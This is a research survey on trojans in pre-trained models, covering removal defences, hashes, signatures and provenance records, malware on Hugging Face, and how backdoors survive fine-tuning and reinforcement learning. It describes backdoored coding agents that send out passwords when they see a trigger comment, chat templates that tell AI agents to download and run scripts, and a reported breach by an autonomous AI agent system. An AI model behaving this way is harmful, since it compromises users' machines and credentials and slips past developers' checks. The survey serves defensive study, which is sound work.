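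Removal methods did no better. FT-SAM, a more elaborate form of fine-tuning, reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets trojan from 95.0% to 20.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 21.9%. A pruning method that needs no clean data failed because it removes channels (groups of weights that each detect one feature) with unusually large weights, and the trojans in encoders did not depend on those channels in particular.

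T-Core starts from the idea that it is easier to find a few things that are almost certainly clean than to find everything that is poisoned. It has four steps:

1. T-Core selects 1% of the images in each class. They must belong to the largest group of images in their class at every layer examined, and they must keep many of the same neighbours from layer to layer. In 212 of 225 test cases, this selection contained no poisoned images.
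2. It expands the selection to between 10% and 20% of the dataset. To do so, it trains the last layers on the remaining data together with deliberately mislabelled copies of the selected images. This makes the network worse at classifying clean images, so the images with the largest errors are probably clean.
3. It looks for suspicious channels in the encoder. It first changes the encoder's normalisation settings, less than 1% of its parameters, until the network performs badly. It then searches for the channels that do most to restore accuracy on the selected images, and marks the 10% that contribute least as untrusted.
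4. It replaces the untrusted channels and the last layers with random weights and trains them on the selected images. It gradually adds more images that appear clean and stops at 90% of the dataset.

The fourth step trains part of the encoder from random weights, but keeps that part small enough to fit into limited memory. In the following results, the encoder has a BadEncoder trojan and the user's data is clean. "No defence" means that the user trained only the last layers.

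| Encoder's training data and new task | ASR, no defence | ASR, T-Core | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, T-Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, traffic signs | 99.6% | 3.9% | 80.8% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 97.6% | 3.8% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 98.5% | 4.3% | 76.6% | 55.2% |
| STL-10, CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | 5.2% | 70.6% | 60.7% |

Zhang and colleagues report ASRs below 10% for all three threats. The last row also qualifies an earlier result that might have suggested freezing the encoder is sometimes safe. Sha and colleagues measured an ASR of only 0.2% for the same attack and the same two datasets when they trained just the classifier. Zhang and colleagues used the trojaned encoders that the attack's inventors had published, so Sha and colleagues' low figure may come from a poorly trained trojan.

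Clean accuracy rose on traffic signs and house numbers, partly because T-Core trains some of the encoder, whereas the comparison network's encoder stays fixed. It fell sharply on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble finding enough clean images in such small datasets. This is a serious limitation because many people rely on transfer learning for lack of data.

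T-Core's results also depend on when the user stops adding images. With a Blended trigger, stopping at 90% of the dataset let in 13 poisoned images and gave an ASR of 5.9%. Stopping at 95% let in 88 and gave an ASR of 79.4%. An attacker who knew how T-Core selects its first images could also defeat it, but only with a fairly strong trigger. Changing each pixel value by 4, on a scale of 0 to 255, gave an ASR of 5.7%, and changing it by 16 gave 92.5%.

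T-Core took about 18 minutes and at most 5.3 gigabytes of graphics memory to process 50,000 images with ResNet18, a small image network. That is not especially fast, since Sha and colleagues ran three epochs of super-fine-tuning on a network of about the same size in about five minutes, although on a powerful server. T-Core's main advantages are that it computes gradients for only part of the network and does not require the user's data to be clean. Zhang and colleagues had similar success with a vision transformer, a different type of image network, but did not test T-Core on language models.

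### Borrowing a second model

Some defences use distillation, in which a user trains one network, the student, to reproduce what another network, the teacher, computes. In Neural Attention Distillation, one of the defences that Sha and colleagues tested, the user first makes a teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the trojaned network on clean data. The user then fine-tunes the original network, the student, to match the teacher as well as label the data correctly. This pushes the weights to change more than training on the labels alone would. Sha and colleagues say that this method removes the trojan but takes a lot of computation.

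This method assumes that the user has some clean data and that the first round of fine-tuning has weakened the trojan in the teacher. If it has not, the student imitates a network that still contains the trojan. A user could instead take a clean model from another source as the teacher, but would need a reason to trust it. This makes sense mainly when that model is less accurate than the suspect one, since otherwise the user could use it directly.

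Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method for encoders. The teacher is the trojaned encoder after fine-tuning, and the student is a new encoder that learns to imitate it on clean images. Because these images do not contain the trigger, the student should not learn the trojan. On the traffic-sign task with a BadEncoder trojan, the method reduced the ASR from 99.6% to 1.5%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 80.8% to 68.1%. On the house-number task with a different trojan, the ASR fell only from 92.7% to 57.7%. Zhang and colleagues think the cluttered house-number pictures allowed the trojan to pass from teacher to student. The method also requires training a complete encoder, which people with little computing power cannot do.

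Users can also merge models by averaging the weights of several networks with the same architecture, hoping that the clean networks will dilute a trojan in one of them. This assumes that the networks do not all contain the same trojan, which is hard to verify if they all derive from one popular base model.

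## The case for reusing only models from verified sources

A user who downloads a clean model has no trojan to remove. Gu and colleagues therefore advise getting pre-trained models only from trusted sources, through channels that guarantee nobody has altered the file on the way. They also want hubs to require digital signatures. They recommend that machine learning adopt these protections against tampering, which software distributors already had in 2017.

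The policy is attractive mainly because it takes little effort. The user needs no clean data, extra training or knowledge of the trigger, and the model loses no accuracy. An ordinary computer can check even a large file in minutes. A company can also vet a model once and use its own stored copy in all its projects. A few repositories on Hugging Face receive nearly all the downloads, so users could restrict themselves to well-known publishers and still have access to most of the models that people use.

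### The Caffe Model Zoo in 2017

Gu and colleagues looked at how people obtained the 39 models in the Caffe Model Zoo, most of them for image recognition. The Zoo was a wiki page whose entries typically linked to a short text file on the code-sharing site GitHub. This file gave the model's name, a download address and a hash, which is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The weights were often too large for GitHub, so most publishers kept them on another server.

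The easiest way for an attacker to interfere was through the wiki, where they could have added a trojaned model or redirected an existing entry to their own text file, which would list the correct hash for the trojaned weights. They could also have broken into the server that held the weights or, if it used an unencrypted connection, replaced the file during the download. In the last two cases, the hash would no longer match. Caffe's download script checked for this, but someone who downloaded the file by hand might not.

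Many users could not have checked, because 22 of the linked entries had no hash. The entry for one popular model, Network in Network, had 49 stars and 24 comments, but its hash did not match the file, and none of the comments mentioned this. The cause was probably innocent. Gu and colleagues suspect that the model's author, who had changed the hash once before, later updated the weights and forgot to change it again. Some users may have noticed and said nothing. Still, an attacker's replacement would have caused the same mismatch, and Gu and colleagues conclude that users were unlikely to detect tampering even when it made the hash invalid.

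A trojan in the Zoo could also have spread beyond Caffe, since scripts existed to convert the Zoo's models for six other machine-learning systems, including Google's TensorFlow and Apple's CoreML.

### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the file holds a digit classifier or a large language model. Changing a single weight gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one.

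The publisher computes *h* = *H*(*m*) for the model file *m* and publishes *h*. The user downloads a file *m*′ and computes *H*(*m*′). If the result equals *h*, then *m*′ is for all practical purposes the same file as *m*.

A matching hash does not show who made the file or how the network behaves. It does not rule out tampering if the hash and the download are on the same page, because an attacker who can change the page can replace both. A hash is more useful if the user gets it from somewhere else, such as the publisher's own website or a colleague who has already vetted the model.

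### What a signature proves

A digital signature connects the hash to a publisher. The publisher creates a private key *sk*, which they keep secret, and a matching public key *pk*, which they give to everyone. They compute the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*)) and distribute it with the model. The user runs Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*′), *s*), which succeeds only if someone with the private key signed that exact file. An intruder who controls the hub can replace the weights but cannot make a valid signature for the new file without *sk*.

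The user must know that *pk* belongs to the publisher they trust. Anyone can create a key pair and use it to put a valid signature on a trojaned model, so somebody has to vouch that the key belongs to the named publisher, and the user has to check the name. The publisher also has to keep the private key safe, since a thief could sign anything with it.

A signature also makes it hard for a publisher to deny having released a model that turns out to contain a trojan, unless its signing key was stolen. The risk to an established company's reputation is a good reason to think that it will not add a trojan deliberately, but a weaker reason to think that nobody has poisoned its data or that all its employees are honest.

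### What a training record proves

A training record, or provenance record, lists the data, program, settings and machines used to train a model, along with any base model. Ideally it includes a hash of each file and a signature from whoever ran the training. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues for such records in reply to the security company Semgrep, which had claimed that nobody can audit AI supply chains because weights can't be inspected. According to flyingpenguin, the real problem is integrity, and what matters is "attested lineage, reproducible training, and tamper evidence". On this view, people can establish where a model came from without explaining how its weights work.

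The signature on a record proves only who made the claims in it. To check them, someone would have to repeat the training. A complete record includes everything that determines the final weights, including the initial weights and the random choices made during training, so another laboratory can repeat the training and compare the hash of its result with the published one. This takes about as much computation as the original training, though one laboratory could do it for all users. The training program must also be written to give identical results each time, because small differences in rounding between computers would change the hash.

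Even a perfect match shows only that the record is accurate, not that the model is clean. If the data contain poisoned examples, the second laboratory will reproduce the trojan. Someone still has to examine the data and the program. The Swiss developers of Apertus published both, so outsiders can at least try to do this, which would be impossible with only the weights.

Attackers have already released malicious software with valid records of this kind. In June 2026, the attackers behind a computer worm called Miasma hijacked the credentials of an automated publishing system and used them to release malicious versions of 32 packages under a Red Hat name on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that the packages carried integrity signatures under SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built. A signed model would have the same weakness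 if an attacker hijacked the system that publishes it.

The following table compares the three checks, assuming that the user carries them out and knows the genuine publisher's public key.

| What the attacker does | Hash beside the download | Publisher's signature | Signed training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the file during the download | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Replaces the file and the hash on the hub | No help | Reveals it | Reveals it |
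| Publishes under a name like the real one | No help | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Takes over the publisher's signing system | No help | No help | No help if the same system signs the record |
| Poisons data that an honest publisher uses | No help | No help | Helps only if someone examines the data |
| Publishes a trojaned model under their own name | No help | No help | Helps only if someone repeats the training and examines the data and program |

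The last two rows matter most for trojans. All three checks can show that the user has the file the publisher released, but the publisher may have released a trojaned network, knowingly or not. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore calls for integrity protection from development through to deployment, and presents research towards a scanner that looks for trojans in the models themselves.

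### Adapted and converted models

Verification is harder when several people have worked on a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches. The user then has to trust both the person who fine-tuned the model and whoever trained the base model. A good record would include the hash of the base model, so that the user could trace the model back to a publisher they know.

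Volunteers often convert language models into formats that suit home computers. Even if they don't intend to change the model's behaviour, the converted file has a different hash from the original, so the original's signature can't verify it. A cautious user can download the signed original and convert it themselves, which takes far less computing than training a model.

Adapters leave the base weights unchanged, so users can still verify the base model's signature, but the adapter itself can hold a trojan. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher used a single adapter to add a trojan to each of five open-weight models with different architectures. The models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried, but inserted malicious code every time they were asked to change a file in the Linux kernel. A signature on the base model would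 still have been valid, so anyone who uses an adapter needs to vet its publisher too.

### How well hubs scan for malware

Hubs can remove some dangerous files before anyone has to decide whether to trust the publisher. Hugging Face uses a tool called Picklescan to check pickle files, which are commonly used to store model weights but can also contain program code. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that got past it. Both contained code that gave an outsider control of the user's computer. The security company ReversingLabs found that their publisher had packed and damaged the files in ways that kept the scanner from recognising the code but still let a computer run it.

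Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner. Help Net Security estimates from screenshots of the deleted pages that the models had been online for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like tests of a new method than a serious attempt to attract users.

Malicious code is not especially rare on the site. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found it in 400 of more than a million models, or about one in 2,500. Trend Micro also proposes practices and tools for extending the systems that protect ordinary software to models, much as Gu and colleagues recommended in 2017.

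### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. By 7 May a repository impersonating it had reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the fake repository's description was almost word for word the same as OpenAI's, but with added instructions to run a program that installed malware on Windows computers. The malware stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data.

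The repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated to make the page look legitimate. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two predictable patterns, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. Nobody knows how many real people ran the program. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical malicious program in six repositories from another account, several of them named after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Hugging Face took down the fake Privacy Filter.

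This case supports the policy but also shows how easily people can misapply it. Someone who chose models by popularity would have considered this one safe, while someone who insisted on OpenAI's own account, which The Hacker News (2026) gives as the home of the real model, would have avoided it. A signature check would also have worked, but only if the user looked for OpenAI's signature and refused to continue without it.

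### The Malspark scan

The widest search for malicious models in 2026 covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The security researcher Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, published on the site Malspark, reports five malicious models from two publishers in the results of 26 November. The models had 2,428 downloads by the following day, though fewer people may have downloaded them because one person can download a model several times. Hugging Face had removed all five by 29 November, when the download count stood at 2,807, according to 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01.

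All five models used GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer. Düzgün's detection tool scans GGUF files without running the model. It looks for suspicious instructions in the chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. It also looks for data hidden in parts of the file that the software for running models ignores.

Two of the models had malware in such a hidden place, and their templates told the model to begin each answer with a command that would start the malware. Chatting with either model was harmless unless the user ran the command. The other three had no malware in the file, but their templates told AI agents to download and run a script when the user's message contained a certain phrase. Düzgün could not establish what the script did, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Скачанные нейросети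 сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026).

These three models are the closest to trojans, since they behaved normally until a trigger appeared. But their hidden behaviour came from a readable template that the user could inspect and replace, rather than from the weights. Düzgün points out that models in other formats also have chat templates, so changing the format does not remove this danger.

The tool does not test how the weights respond to a trigger. It can make a cleaned copy of an infected file, but the copy has the same weights, so it would keep any trojan in them. The scan also counted only malicious models that were still online, so it left out earlier ones such as the fake Privacy Filter. Its result of five in 3.27 million is a minimum for malicious models and gives no estimate for trojaned ones. The JFrog figure is far higher, but it comes from a different search for different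 kinds of code, so comparing the two does not show that malware has become rarer.

The publisher of the two models with hidden malware changed their templates on 26 November, after uploading them. A user who checked the template before that date and later downloaded an update without checking again would have received the malicious version. Users can prevent this by recording the hash of the version they vetted and checking every update as they would a new model.

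### What most attackers on hubs have done

Many attackers use Hugging Face only to host files or web pages. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog found 3,501 pages for hosted applications that directed Roblox players to password-stealing malware. The attackers also created 201 model repositories, but these contained fake pages or nothing. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a fake antivirus app that downloaded its malware from the site. Neither attack required the victim to run a neural network.

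Using only models from known publishers would have avoided nearly every attack described here. 黃 reports that newly registered accounts published the five models from the Malspark scan, and the fake Privacy Filter came from an account with no connection to OpenAI. These attackers wanted passwords, money or control of a computer, which ordinary malware gives them quickly. An attacker who goes to the trouble of training a trojan may be more patient. They could publish useful models for years before adding a trojan to one, or poison data that a respected publisher collects. In either case, the user would find nothing suspicious about the source.

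### Whether the July 2026 breach altered any models

A hub that many people trust is a valuable target for attackers. In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure through a malicious dataset, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The system obtained several of the company's credentials, then moved between internal systems over a weekend.

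Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and said the company had checked its published software packages and found them clean. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later found no unauthorised change to its code and no unauthorised package in the software it released. It also found that the machines it examined had not written to its databases.

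There is therefore no evidence that the breach altered any model. According to the same account, however, the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder lacked the access needed to release one. Anyone who had recorded their models' hashes before July could check for themselves whether the files had changed. Publishers' signatures would let everyone else do the same, provided the publishers had kept their private keys off the hub.

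### How common trojaned models are

None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of a trojan in the weights of a public model. This is only weak evidence that such trojans are rare, because the people who discovered these attacks were looking for malicious programs, suspicious templates and fake accounts. A trojan in the weights leaves none of these signs, and its victims may mistake its effects for ordinary network errors.

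Better evidence would require testing enough models with a detector that can find trojans. If a share *p* of models contains trojans, and a detector finds a fraction *s* of them, the probability of finding none in *n* randomly chosen models is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once *p* is greater than about 3/(*ns*). With a perfect detector, 3,000 clean results would make it unlikely that more than one model in 1,000 contains a trojan. With a detector that finds a tenth of trojans, the same results would make only a share above one in 100 unlikely. The Malspark scan covered a very large number of models, but it could not detect trojans in the weights (*s* = 0), so it set no limit on the share of models that contain them.

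Researchers have better evidence on how easy trojans are to make. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, added one to an open-weight language model in 2026. She first fine-tuned a model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then taught it to write code with a flaw that would let attackers run commands on someone else's machine. Digital Trends reports that ten poisoned examples were enough to make it do this reliably, and that the whole process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

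*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a demonstration model that adds malicious code to web pages. Building it required fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. When the same method is applied to fraud detection, the model classifies every email from its creator's domain as safe. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft's security teams, discusses how poisoned datasets and models can make coding agents run an attacker's code, in which case the trojan can do the same damage as malware.

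These demonstrations show that many people have the money and skill to make trojans. They do not show how many people have done so, or that an attacker could persuade anyone to use the result, which is hard for an unknown account. If people used only models from established publishers, an attacker would have to compromise one of those publishers or its data, which is much harder than spending an hour and $100 on fine-tuning.

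## Whether trojans survive transfer learning

A user who is unsure of a model's source may hope that adapting the model to a new task will disable any trojan in it. To test this, researchers put a trojan into a network, retrain the network on clean data as an unsuspecting user would, and measure how often the trigger still works. Attack success rates (ASRs) after retraining range from 0% to 100%. They depend heavily on how much of the network the user retrains and whether the attacker designed the trojan to survive retraining.

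### A traffic-sign network with frozen layers

Gu and colleagues imagined a user who downloads their trojaned network for American traffic signs and adapts it to Swedish ones. The Swedish dataset has five classes and the American one has three, so the user replaces the last three layers with randomly initialised ones. The user trains these on clean Swedish photographs and keeps the convolutional layers frozen. For comparison, the researchers did the same with an American network that had no trojan. They also tried stronger trojans, in which the attacker had amplified the neurons that responded only to the sticker.

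| Network for Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| From the honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the trojaned network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From the trojaned network, moderately strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| From the trojaned network, heavily strengthened | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The sticker lowered the honestly trained network's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the trojaned network's by 13.3, so the trojan accounts for about 11 points. The effect was much weaker than in the American network, which had correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the yellow square. The user had replaced the layers that turned the trojan's signal into wrong answers, and had not trained the new layers on images with the sticker.

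The effect also varied between classes. On mandatory signs, the trojaned network lost 22 points and the clean one lost 5. On warning signs, they lost 23 and 17 points, so most of the loss there came from the sticker itself.

The neurons that responded only to the sticker in the American network also did so in the Swedish one because the layers before them had not changed, which is why strengthening them worked. With the moderately strengthened trojan, accuracy on signs with the trigger was 25 points lower than the untrojaned network's, and accuracy on clean signs was 4.4 points lower, at 68.3%. A user with no untrojaned network for comparison might not find 68.3% suspicious. The heavily strengthened trojan lowered accuracy on clean signs by 13.3 points, which is harder to overlook.

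Attackers have since become much better at exploiting frozen layers, as BadEncoder shows.

### Training all the layers

The Latent Backdoor attack (Yao et al., 2019) puts a trojan in layers that the attacker expects the user to freeze. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) reports that the attack's success rate falls from 99% to 0% if the user fine-tunes all the layers instead. Full fine-tuning weakened the BadEncoder attack in much the same way.

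Jin and colleagues then built a trojan to survive full fine-tuning. Their attacker also conceals it before release, so the trigger has almost no effect until the user fine-tunes the network. In one experiment they adapted ResNet-50, a standard image network, from everyday photographs to remote-sensing images, which show land from above. The trigger was supposed to make the network classify any image as a parking lot. It succeeded on 0.01% of images before the user's clean fine-tuning and on 87.1% afterwards.

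In this case the user's own training activated the trojan, though Jin and colleagues do not claim to have established the mechanism. They found that the trojan survived better if the attacker had also trained the network on the user's ordinary task. Their explanation is that the trojan and the task then rely on the same features, which makes the trojan harder for fine-tuning to erase.

The following table compares their trojan with three earlier ones. Like theirs, FAB and Hibernated should become active only after fine-tuning. The tissue images are microscope pictures that the network has to classify as tumour or no tumour, and the attacker wants it to answer "no tumour".

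| Network and new task | Latent Backdoor | FAB | Hibernated | Poison-then-Hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, remote sensing | 2.3% | 22.4% | 12.3% | 87.1% |
| CLIP, remote sensing | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50, tissue | 50.7% | 97.4% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| CLIP, tissue | 49.4% | 59.9% | 53.1% | 73.3% |

These ASRs count every image that ends up with the attacker's label, including images for which that label is correct. A trigger with no effect would score about 50% on the tissue images, which have two classes, and about 2% on the remote-sensing images, which have 45. The Latent Backdoor therefore had no effect in any of the four tests, and the highest figure in the table, 97.8%, overstates the trigger's effect.

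Jin and colleagues also report a stricter success rate, which excludes images that already belong to the attacker's class and counts a success only if the trigger makes the network switch its answer to the attacker's label. They measured it on tissue images from a hospital that contributed nothing to the user's fine-tuning data. With ResNet-50, the rate was 71.8% for Poison-then-Hide, 63.3% for Hibernated, 58.3% for FAB and 1.9% for the Latent Backdoor.

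The paper's introduction puts earlier attacks at 1–3% under full fine-tuning. That holds for CLIP on remote-sensing images, but on the tissue task two of the earlier trojans survived as well. One of them, Hibernated, dates from 2022, so full fine-tuning was already failing against some published attacks before *Poison-then-Hide*.

### When the attacker has to guess the task

Poison-then-Hide works only if the attacker knows roughly what task the network will be used for and has some examples of the class they want it to output. Someone who wanted to sabotage pneumonia detection, for instance, might collect a limited number of public chest X-rays. These requirements are realistic for common tasks, but much less so for a company that wants to sort photographs of its own machine parts.

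The attacker's guess about the user's data does not have to be exact. In one test, the attacker prepared the trojan with one remote-sensing dataset and the user fine-tuned on another. The pictures in the two datasets looked quite different, but both sets included parking lots. With ResNet-50, the trojan still reached 87.5% by the stricter measure.

The attack failed when the attacker's and user's datasets differed more. The attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers, and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits. Although both datasets contain the same ten digits, the stricter rate fell from 45.2% to 0.04%. The network still classified 99.4% of clean handwritten digits correctly.

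Results also varied between networks. CLIP, trained on images and their captions, was harder to attack than ResNet-50, and the outcome varied widely between runs. Jin and colleagues think clean fine-tuning changes CLIP's features more than ResNet-50's. With another network, DINOv2, the trojan reached 39.7% by the stricter measure on the second remote-sensing dataset. On house numbers, Poison-then-Hide was hardly better than the older attacks, with an ordinary ASR of 54.1% against 52.3% for FAB and 53.8% for Hibernated.

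Having far more clean data than the attacker did not protect the user. When the user had about 200 times as many images of house numbers, the ASR was still 55.3%. In a separate test, the ASR fell to zero when the user had every image that the attacker had poisoned, without the trigger and with the correct label. With half of those images, the trojan survived in only some runs. A user can hardly arrange this overlap deliberately without knowing which images the attacker chose, but it could happen by accident if both use the same public dataset.

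Training more of the weights did not necessarily help either. In a single run on house numbers, training only an adapter with 2.5% of the parameters left an attack success rate of 55.0%, almost the same as after full fine-tuning.

A trojan of this kind can also come back after the user appears to have removed it. Fine-Pruning reduced the ASR on the remote-sensing task to 20%, but it lowered accuracy so much that a user would want to fine-tune again, and the extra fine-tuning raised the ASR to 48%. MIMIC, a distillation method that uses a second, clean network as the teacher, reduced the ASR to 0.3%. Another round of fine-tuning on clean data raised it to 6.7%, or to 19.9% if the user had applied MIMIC before adapting the network rather than after. Sha and colleagues had found that a removed trojan returns quickly if the user later trains on poisoned data, but here training on clean data was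 enough to raise the ASR again.

### Software agents

Companies that build software agents (language models that use tools to edit and run code) often start from another company's model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 and then trained it further in several stages, including two common ones. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate records of good work. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

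In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trojan survives both stages in three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Their trojan makes the agent send the attacker a file of passwords and keys when it comes across a certain comment in the code. The attacker knows what sort of work the agent will do and which software it will run in, but has none of the developer's training data.

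The developer fine-tuned each model on 5,000 records of successfully completed tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,600 more tasks. The researchers tested an ordinary trojan and one that the attacker had trained further before release to survive the developer's training. They tested each in 100 situations that contained the trigger, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent issued the complete malicious command. The ordinary trojan had an ASR of 100% before the developer's training.

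| Model | Ordinary trojan after fine-tuning | Ordinary trojan after reinforcement learning | Prepared trojan after fine-tuning | Prepared trojan after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary trojan's effect but never all of it. Reinforcement learning changed almost nothing, and a difference of one or two points represents only one or two of the 100 situations. In every case the agent behaved normally in the same situations without the trigger, so the developer would have had no sign that any of the trojan's effect remained.

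The researchers also tested the models with the comment placed as early as possible, when the agent had done little work. The ordinary trojan was usually weaker there. On the 7-billion model it was at 2% both before and after reinforcement learning. On the 30-billion model it rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The rise could be chance, since there were only 100 situations, and Zhan and colleagues leave the cause open.

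Reinforcement learning probably moved the weights much less than fine-tuning did, which may explain why it had so little effect. The developer's learning rate was a hundred times lower, and there were 150 steps instead of 3,000. The rewards also depended only on whether the agent solved its task, and the tasks did not contain the trigger, so nothing penalised the malicious behaviour.

Earlier studies had similar results with other kinds of reinforcement learning. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code when a trigger appeared. The models still did so after safety training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration they inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after this training, which could have been noise or a side effect of the models becoming more capable. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), by Boisvert and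 colleagues, found that reinforcement learning made agents better at their ordinary tasks and left the ASR essentially unchanged.

The experiment on the largest model has a serious weakness. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 standard programming problems. After the attacker added the trojan, it solved only 20, and the developer's training did not repair the damage. A developer who expected the original's abilities would have noticed immediately. The two smaller models solved none of the problems before the attack, so the trojan did not make them look worse, but even after training they solved fewer than one in ten. Zhan and colleagues have shown that trojans can survive the training that developers use, but so far only in agents too weak for many people to want to use.

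### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues explain survival by two properties of the published model. The first is the trojan's initial strength, meaning how strongly the model associates the trigger with the attacker's output. The second is its compatibility with the user's training. Let *L*ₜ be the trojan's loss, *g*ₜ the gradient of that loss, and *g* the gradient of the loss on the user's clean data. One step of fine-tuning with learning rate η moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ − η*g*, and for a small step

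*L*ₜ(θ₀ − η*g*) ≈ *L*ₜ(θ₀) − η(*g*ₜ · *g*).

A trojan with a low *L*ₜ(θ₀) is strong, so its loss can rise further before it stops working. A step of the user's training raises that loss and weakens the trojan if *g*ₜ · *g* is negative, but strengthens the trojan while the model learns the ordinary task if the product is positive.

The usual argument for retraining assumes that the trojan's loss is at a minimum, where *g*ₜ is zero. An attacker can instead publish weights at which this loss is above its minimum and the user's training is likely to lower it. In all three models, the product was negative for the ordinary trojan and slightly positive for the prepared one.

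To separate the two properties, the researchers made many variants of one trojaned model. Among variants with about the same compatibility, the ASR after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest trojans to as much as 95% for the strongest. ASR also generally rose with compatibility among variants of similar strength. The formula describes only small steps near the published weights, so it cannot predict the result of thousands of steps or of reinforcement learning.

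Users cannot measure either property, because both calculations require the trigger. But they choose the data, which affects *g*. The attacker has to estimate *g* from their own data, and the estimate is likely to be worse if the user's data are unusual.

### More training and different data

Zhan and colleagues also continued fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model that carried the ordinary trojan. Doubling the training on the same 5,000 records lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%, and a further 800 updates brought it to 16%. They then went back to the model at 17% and fine-tuned it on 4,871 records it had never seen, which reduced the ASR to 2%.

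New data therefore seem much more useful to the developer than repeated training on old data, but the comparison is not fair. The run on new data was almost four times as long as the final run on old data. The new records also came from failed attempts at tasks, while the old ones came from successful attempts. The researchers did not check whether learning from failures made the agent worse at its job.

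An earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's and developer's datasets shared some material, suggests that similar data help the attacker. After fine-tuning, the ordinary trojan still had an ASR of 49% on the 3-billion model and 40% on the 7-billion one, compared with 8% and 20% in the main experiment. The prepared trojan still had 74% and 80%. The attacker's datasets differed in other ways too, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference. But the lower figures in the main experiment come from datasets with no tasks in common, and an attacker and a developer who both want coding data may well download the same public collection.

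### What a 20% success rate means for an attacker

An attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a high ASR. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten tries give a chance of about 89% at an ASR of 20%, 52% at 7%, and 18% at 2%. At 2%, an attacker would need about 110 tries to reach 89%.

Real tries are not fully independent. Zhan and colleagues ran each situation once and took the model's most likely output at every step, so repeating a situation would normally give the same result. Their 20% is therefore the share of situations in which the trojan worked, not its chance of working on each try. An attacker who put the comment into ten similar files of one project might fail in all of them, while the chance of at least one success across ten unrelated projects would be closer to the calculated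 89%.

The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the application. A comment in a popular public code library could reach many agents, and most people who noticed it would not find it suspicious. One success is enough to steal a password. An attacker who has to stick a label on a physical object gets fewer tries and runs a greater risk with each one.

### Language models that users fine-tune several times

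A user may fine-tune a model on several tasks in turn, which gives a trojan more opportunities to fade. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* on three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trojan made the model refuse to answer when asked whether a text was positive or negative. The user first fine-tuned the model on clean examples of that task, then on mathematics and programming.

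The first round mostly removed a simple trojan from the two larger models, cutting its ASR from 87% to 4% on one and from 46% to 0% on the other. On the smallest model, its ASR was still 70%. A trojan that the attacker made by editing the weights directly initially worked only about half the time, but neither round weakened it in the two larger models. A trojan the attacker had prepared for fine-tuning kept an ASR of 99–100% on all three.

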